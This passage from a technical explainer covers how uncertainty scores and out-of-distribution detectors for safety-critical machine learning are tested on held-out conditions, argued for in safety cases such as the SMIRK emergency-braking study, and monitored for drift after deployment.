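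Shifts comes closest to testing a system that abstains. In its weather task, models trained on data from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, then predicted rain and snow in snowy and polar climates from May to July. An ensemble's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 46.7%. Malinin and colleagues then replaced the model's predictions with the correct answers, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how quickly the error fell. The result improves with both a more accurate model and a better uncertainty score. The test also assumes that the fallback is never wrong, but most real fallbacks make mistakes.

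### The invisible gorilla effect

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that OOD detectors are better at flagging an unfamiliar object if its colour resembles the part of the image that the classifier relies on. The pattern is similar to one in a psychology experiment, where people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

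Researchers trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without ink marks or colour charts, then tested detectors on images that contained them. Skin lesions are reddish, so red ink counted as similar to the lesions and green, purple or black ink as dissimilar. The study covered 40 detectors with 3,795 settings on seven benchmarks, which included chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of factory parts.

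On the skin images, detectors based on the network's internal features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the colour was dissimilar, while detectors based on its output lost only 1.5. The smaller loss is a weak reason to prefer the output-based detectors, because none of them exceeded an AUROC of 0.77 on the colour charts. The best feature-based detectors reached about 0.97 on similar colours and 0.95 on dissimilar ones.

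The X-ray experiment is the best evidence that the cause lies in what the classifier learned. The classifier was trained to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright, and the unfamiliar object was a small square. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell by an average of 6.3% as the square went from bright to dark. When the researchers darkened the hearts and retrained the classifier, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones.

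The missed images matter because purple ink reduced the skin classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and black ink by about nine. A developer who had tested the detector only with red ink would have overestimated its protection against both.

Anthony and colleagues suggest this happens because colour changes tend to move an image's features in directions that already vary widely among the training images, and the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to those directions. Removing five of them narrowed the gap for several detectors. The researchers identified the directions from images of colour charts, and the repair also worked on a second kind of object, ink. It still required examples of unfamiliar objects in different colours.

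The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The two factory benchmarks had only 16 and 18 unfamiliar images, and the main results use the best setting for each detector. A developer who has to choose the settings in advance should expect lower AUROCs.

### Holding out whole conditions

A random split of the data puts every condition in both the training set and the test set, so it can't show what happens in an uncovered condition. A more informative test withholds whole conditions:

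1. Divide the conditions into three groups, one for training, one for choosing the score and threshold, and one for the final test. Keep all recordings of the same event in one group.
2. Fix the model, score, threshold and pass mark before looking at the final group.
3. Weight the overall result by how often each condition occurs in deployment.
4. Report the answer rate and selective risk for each condition separately.
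5. Send the withheld cases to the real fallback, and record its errors and delays.

Steps 3 and 4 belong together. Suppose a driving system answers 95% of ordinary scenes, with a selective risk of 1%, and 40% of scenes with closed lanes, with a selective risk of 30%. If each kind makes up half the test, the overall selective risk is 9.6%. If closed lanes make up 2% of scenes, as they might in deployment, it is 1.2%. The first figure overstates the fleet's risk, and the second doesn't show how high the risk is in scenes with closed lanes. The Shifts weather test appears to use about equal numbers of familiar and shifted cases, so its overall results also need to be reweighted to match deployment.

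The test can also estimate how much missing data the signal replaces. To do this, the developer trains a second model with examples of the held-out condition and compares the two. Suppose the test includes 1,000 closed lanes:

| System | Errors |
|---|---|
| Model without closed-lane data, answering everything | 420 |
| The same model with a score and human operators | 150 |
| Model trained on closed lanes, answering everything | 60 |

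Abstention prevented 270 errors, 75% of the 360 that data would have prevented, but it required 600 requests for help. Of the remaining 150 errors, the model made 120 on the 400 scenes it answered, and the operators made 30. If the operators also answered too late in 100 cases, there would be 250 errors, and abstention would prevent only 47% as many as data. A developer who tested only the uncertainty score would miss this drop.

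Koh and colleagues make part of this comparison for several of their datasets. A model that finds heads of wheat in photographs had an accuracy of 49.6% in countries missing from its training data, and 63.3% when the training data included those countries. An abstaining system would have to make up that difference through its fallback.

Large pretrained models complicate the first step. A developer can remove every snowy road from the fine-tuning data, but the pretrained model may have been trained on thousands of images of them. Anthony and colleagues excluded such models from their study for this reason. If the deployed model uses the same pretraining, the test still shows how it handles snow, but gives little evidence about conditions that were also missing from the pretraining data.

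Many developers will also want to retrain on all the conditions before deployment. The final model should be better, but the test results were measured on the earlier one. Since detector rankings can change from model to model, the developer should at least repeat the test with different conditions held out and check that the results are similar.

### Conditions nobody thought of

The test is meant to support trust in the uncertainty score under unforeseen conditions, but testers can only hold out conditions they have already thought of. Better definitions don't remove this problem because, as Anthony and colleagues point out, a fixed boundary between familiar and out-of-distribution inputs would assume a perfect detector.

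Adding more test images of the same conditions provides little evidence about whether an uncertainty score works in other conditions. Suppose a score works perfectly in 80% of conditions and fails completely in the rest. If a developer tests it on thirty images of one randomly chosen condition, it has an 80% chance of passing on all of them. If the thirty images come from thirty different randomly chosen conditions, that chance falls to about 1 in 800. The WILDS tumour dataset has 455,954 images but only five hospitals, so it provides precise results for those hospitals but little evidence about others.

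Testing more conditions helps, within limits. By the rule of three, a score that works in 30 out of 30 conditions probably fails in fewer than 10% of all conditions, provided the 30 are a random sample. A list written by engineers isn't random, because it favours conditions that are common, easy to name or already known to cause trouble. The engineers may also have designed the sensors and the score with those conditions in mind.

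Splitting the data by date instead of using a list can reduce this bias. The developer trains the model and sets the threshold using only data from before a certain day, then runs the system on a random sample of everything the fleet recorded afterwards. People label the sample and sort the failures into conditions only at the end. A pedestrian detector trained on data from before electric scooters became common would then be tested on them even if nobody had thought to list them. One of the WILDS datasets is split in a similar way, with satellite images from before 2013 for training and images from 2016 onwards for testing.

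A split by date still misses conditions too rare to have occurred, and future shifts may differ from past ones. The sample people label must also be random, because labeling only the cases the score flagged would miss every error made with high confidence.

Failures in these tests are more informative than successes. If a score fails to flag most errors in a held-out condition as ordinary as fog, there is little reason to trust it in stranger ones. If it flags most of them, how much to trust it elsewhere still depends on how similar the other conditions are to the one tested.

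Knowing why a score failed can be more useful for testing new classifiers than knowing how often it failed. The gorilla study links missed detections to a colour difference between the unfamiliar object and whatever the classifier relies on. The link held for images of skin lesions and hearts, so a developer with a new classifier can look for the same weakness by adding objects of contrasting colours to its images. The developer doesn't need to guess which objects will appear in deployment, but the test covers only this kind of failure.

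## Making the case for deployment and monitoring it afterwards

Even after thorough testing, an uncertainty score will have been shown to work in only some conditions. Safety engineers usually decide whether to release the system based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues add that the developer must get the safety case approved before deployment and maintain it for as long as the system operates.

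In the safety case, a monitor (a score with a threshold that runs alongside the model) supports the claim that the remaining risk from conditions the data doesn't cover is small enough.

### What the claim depends on

Hodge and colleagues review how OOD detection can contribute to a safety case at each stage of development. Their stages and warnings suggest six sub-claims, each needing its own evidence.

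| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The ODD matches where the system will really operate | Records from the intended sites |
| Uncovered conditions inside the ODD are rare | A Good–Turing estimate or a random sample of field data |
| The monitor flags most of the model's errors in them | Tests on held-out conditions, with separate results for each |
| The alarm comes early enough | The longest running time on the real hardware, plus the fallback's delay |
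| The fallback is safe and has enough capacity | Its error rate, and rehearsals with many alarms at once |
| All of this stays true in use | A monitoring plan that says who must act on each alert |

The requirements behind these sub-claims have to be measurable. Hodge and colleagues contrast a requirement for "a robust OOD detector" with one that states a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. They also found that very few papers report running times, and even fewer report worst-case times. They consider ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout useful for checking a model before release, but inadequate during operation for most safety-critical systems. This seriously limits ensembles, which otherwise have the best record under shift.

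*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor that a safety case can combine. An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions against the specification, and an OOD monitor checks the input against the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's internal state or output for signs of failure, such as a label that keeps changing from frame to frame. In Tempe, an ODD monitor would have raised no alarm, but a monitor for unstable labels might have raised one.

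A simple formula shows how the sub-claims combine. Let λ be the number of encounters with uncovered conditions per million miles and d the share of them that the monitor flags. Let e be the model's error rate on the encounters it doesn't flag, b the fallback's error rate on those it does, and h the chance that an error injures someone. Then:

injuries per million miles = λ × [(1 − d) × e + d × b] × h

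If λ is 100, d is 90%, e is 30%, b is 2% and h is 1%, the result is 0.048 injuries per million miles. If the monitor flags only half of the encounters, so that d is 50%, the figure rises to 0.16. If d stays at 90% but λ is 1,000, it rises to 0.48. Testing the monitor gives an estimate of d but no information about λ, and a developer with little data on rare conditions is likely to know λ least well.

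One of Hodge and colleagues' main warnings is that some researchers treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. The formula also explains this concern, because a detector that is right 99% of the time can still leave serious hazards, depending on how often its errors occur and what they lead to. The formula leaves out harm from false alarms, such as a car braking suddenly on a clear road.

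### SMIRK, a published safety case

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. A group of Swedish researchers and companies built it so they could publish a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows AMLAS, a University of York method that calls for 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. The group kept the ODD very small: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

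When the radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, called an autoencoder, compresses that part of the image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder learned to do this on the training images, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt version suggests that the object is unfamiliar, in which case the system doesn't brake.

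When SMIRK abstains, the car therefore keeps driving. Borg and colleagues wanted to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. They reasoned that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can't counteract sudden braking. This is a defensible choice for a driver-assistance system, but it relies on the driver paying attention.

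An independent team tested the component on 208,884 simulated images. The images included three figures absent from the training data: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The OOD objects were cubes and pyramids.

| Measure | Requirement | Without OOD detector | With OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
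| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the OOD detector meets every requirement. But their written requirements say that 99% of sequences should contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail. Their reported results use a limit of 3% and count 2.3% as a pass. Under the requirements as written, neither version passes all four tests, because the one without the detector makes too many false detections and the one with it has more than one miss in too many sequences.

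The averages also don't show which pedestrians the system misses. The OOD detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m. Of these, 2,546 were of the construction worker, the only man in the test data. If he appeared in a third of the close-range pedestrian images, as the design of the data implies, the system missed him in about 9% of them. That is above the 7% limit, which Borg and colleagues apply to the overall rate. They examine children separately as the most troublesome group, but the OOD detector added far more misses of the worker than of children.

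Without the OOD detector, the system had missed the worker in less than 0.1% of all his images. The detector presumably rejected him because he looked unlike the three people in the training data. Like the snowy stop sign, he was an unfamiliar input that the model handled correctly, but here abstaining could kill someone. The problem had barely shown up in an earlier internal test with two other pedestrians, where the detector added only about 20 misses within 80 m.

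The detector removed 307 of the 330 false detections within 80 m, but added nine misses for each one it removed. About half of the 330 were pyramids. The rest were children whose outlines the network had drawn badly, and braking for them would have been right. In this test, 97% of the images contained a pedestrian. On a road where most objects are not pedestrians, the detector would prevent more false detections for each miss it added.

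Tests of the whole system went better. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake in 13 other encounters with moving shapes. It also passed when the tests were repeated with small random changes. But only four of the 25 pedestrian encounters involved the construction worker. Even if we count their repeats as independent, that gives eight successes, which rule out only failure rates above about 31% at 95% confidence.

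The evidence about unknown objects is weaker still. The project's only OOD examples were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, a variety Borg and colleagues acknowledge is very limited. The detector was also unreliable within 10 m, so they switched it off there. An earlier version that examined the whole image showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog but couldn't reject the shapes. The final version examines only the area around the object, so the system would need another monitor to detect when it had left its ODD.

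SMIRK is still a valuable example because its developers published enough detail for others to find these problems, rather than reporting only that all requirements were met.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Much of the published guidance tells developers to make an argument like this, but Borg and colleagues note that each organisation has to work out how to collect the evidence and show that it is sufficient.

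ISO 21448 (2022) covers cases where a road vehicle works as designed but the design can't handle a situation safely. In the process that Borg and colleagues describe, the developer first tests known hazardous scenarios, then searches for unknown ones and estimates how likely the vehicle is to meet a scenario that leads to dangerous behaviour. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer has to change the system. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, including training data, safety arguments and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less consensus than a full ISO standard.

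UL 4600, first published in 2020, makes the safety case central to evaluating autonomous products. It requires developers to track measurements that would reveal when a claim in the safety case has stopped being true, but it doesn't prescribe a technology. The requirements in all three documents bind a company only if it claims to conform or if a law or contract obliges it to.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on how applicants can show that a machine learning system is trustworthy. Dario and colleagues cite EASA as one of several authorities that stress the need for OOD monitoring. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on proposed rules for AI, which have no legal force unless adopted.

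A law passed in 2022 allows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance on how to write such a plan is advisory. Its draft guidance of January 2025, also advisory, recommended that manufacturers plan how to monitor an AI device's performance after release.

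### Single alarms and gradual drift

When one input triggers an alarm, the system abstains immediately. The number of alarms over an hour or a week can also show the developer that the deployment distribution has changed, even when no single alarm is convincing evidence of this.

If a monitor flags 5% of familiar inputs and a system receives 2,000 inputs an hour, the developer should expect about 100 alarms an hour, with a standard deviation of about 10. A control chart, a tool from industrial quality control, might alert the developer when the count goes above 130. If uncovered conditions rise from nothing to 3% of inputs and the monitor flags 80% of them, the expected count is 145, so the chart will probably alert the developer within an hour. Without any change, it will raise a false alert about once a month. That estimate assumes independent inputs, so conditions that affect the whole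 fleet at once, such as a rainstorm, could trigger alerts more often.

The chart fails if the monitor gives the new inputs ordinary scores. Developers can instead compare the inputs directly with the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With a million inputs in each sample, a gap of only 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant, though it may not affect accuracy. As in the COVID-19 case study, developers can't use a test that detects shift everywhere to find where the model is failing.

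Hodge and colleagues point out that shifts happen at very different speeds. The lights in a warehouse can fail in an instant, while the plants around a farm robot grow over weeks. If the developer compares each week's data only with the previous week's, slow growth may never trigger an alert. The developer can avoid this by also comparing each week's data with the original training data.

### Late labels and tired operators

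Tests on inputs can't detect pure concept shift, so developers also need correct labels for deployment inputs, which may arrive late. Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans a day, its error rate rises from 2% to 5%, and doctors take six months to confirm a diagnosis. The system will make about 5,400 extra errors before doctors confirm the first diagnoses for scans read after the change. Having experts promptly review a random sample shortens the wait, but a small sample can still miss a modest shift for a long time.

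The people who answer alarms can also become less reliable. If one input in 1,000 comes from an uncovered condition, a monitor that catches 80% of these inputs and flags 5% of the rest will produce only one correct alarm in 63. An operator who dismisses every alarm without looking will be right more than 98% of the time. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms make operators distrust a detector.

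Some false alarms come from changes that don't matter for the task. In an example that Hodge and colleagues take from earlier work, a robot learns to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings. A general novelty detector may flag a black ceiling, even though it doesn't affect where the robot can drive. A better detector would ignore the ceiling, but its developer would first have to establish that ceilings are irrelevant.

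### Who may change the threshold

Operators who get too many alarms will be tempted to raise the threshold. This reduces their workload immediately, while the extra errors may take months to appear. A company could respond by letting operators make the system only more cautious, but more abstention isn't always safer. It can overload remote staff, as it did during the San Francisco blackout, and it would make SMIRK brake for fewer pedestrians.

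Any change to the threshold alters the answer rate, the selective risk and the fallback's workload, so it undermines the evidence for several sub-claims at once. The person who approves the change should therefore be responsible for the safety case and not for the size of the queue. In an emergency, operators need to act without waiting for new tests, so the safety case can include pre-approved actions, such as closing a district to new trips after a given number of unanswered requests. Similarly, under the FDA's approved change plans, the manufacturer and the regulator agree on the permitted changes in advance.

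### From flagged cases to a new safety case

Flagged inputs are useful training data because they come from conditions the system meets in use. People label them and decide whether each group of inputs belongs inside the ODD. The developer can then collect more examples of a condition or narrow the ODD to exclude it. Hodge and colleagues say that a lasting shift in the data will probably require full retraining of the model. The developer must then retrain the detector too, and update the ODD and the safety case.

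Retraining the detector can make it stop raising alarms too early. Suppose a developer adds 50 images of snowy roads to the training data. A nearest-neighbour detector may then treat snow as familiar and stop flagging it, although 50 images are far too few for the model to learn to drive in snow. The developer can guard against this by keeping a separate rule that makes the system abstain in snow until the new model passes a test in those conditions.

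Flagged cases don't include confident errors, so the developer also needs a random sample of answered inputs and reports from people outside the company. SFMTA reports that one afternoon in June 2025, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. This was evidence, six months before the blackout, that the fallback lacked capacity, and a maintained safety case should include such evidence.

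### Deploying before the data are complete

Supporters of early deployment argue that some rare conditions will appear only in use, so waiting for complete data would mean waiting forever. They say a monitor can limit the harm these conditions cause while collecting the examples needed to improve the model. The argument is convincing when the fallback is already safe and has spare capacity. For example, a hospital where radiologists currently read every scan can let a model read a few easy ones and keep sending the rest to the radiologists.

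A monitor can make people confident about gaps nobody has measured. A week without alarms may mean that conditions are familiar or that the monitor can't detect what has changed, so a manager who treats it as proof of low risk is assuming that the monitor works. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant machine learning, notes that runtime monitors typically report whether the system has violated a constraint, without quantifying confidence in the probability of failure.

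How much this matters depends on the size of the deployment. In the example above, uncertainty about λ alone left the risk anywhere from 0.048 to 0.48 injuries per million miles. A pilot of 100,000 miles would cause between 0.005 and 0.05 injuries on average, while a fleet driving 100 million miles would cause between 5 and 48. The same evidence could therefore be enough to justify the pilot but far from enough to justify the fleet.

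The pilot can also reduce the uncertainty if people review some of the driving the monitor didn't flag. Checking a random tenth of all the driving should turn up about one uncovered encounter if λ is 100 and about ten if it is 1,000. That is usually enough to tell the two values apart, but it is weak evidence of how well the monitor works. Even if the monitor flagged all ten, it could still be missing a quarter of such encounters. A developer should therefore expand in steps and decide beforehand what evidence each step requires. A new city needs another pilot, because λ may be quite different there.
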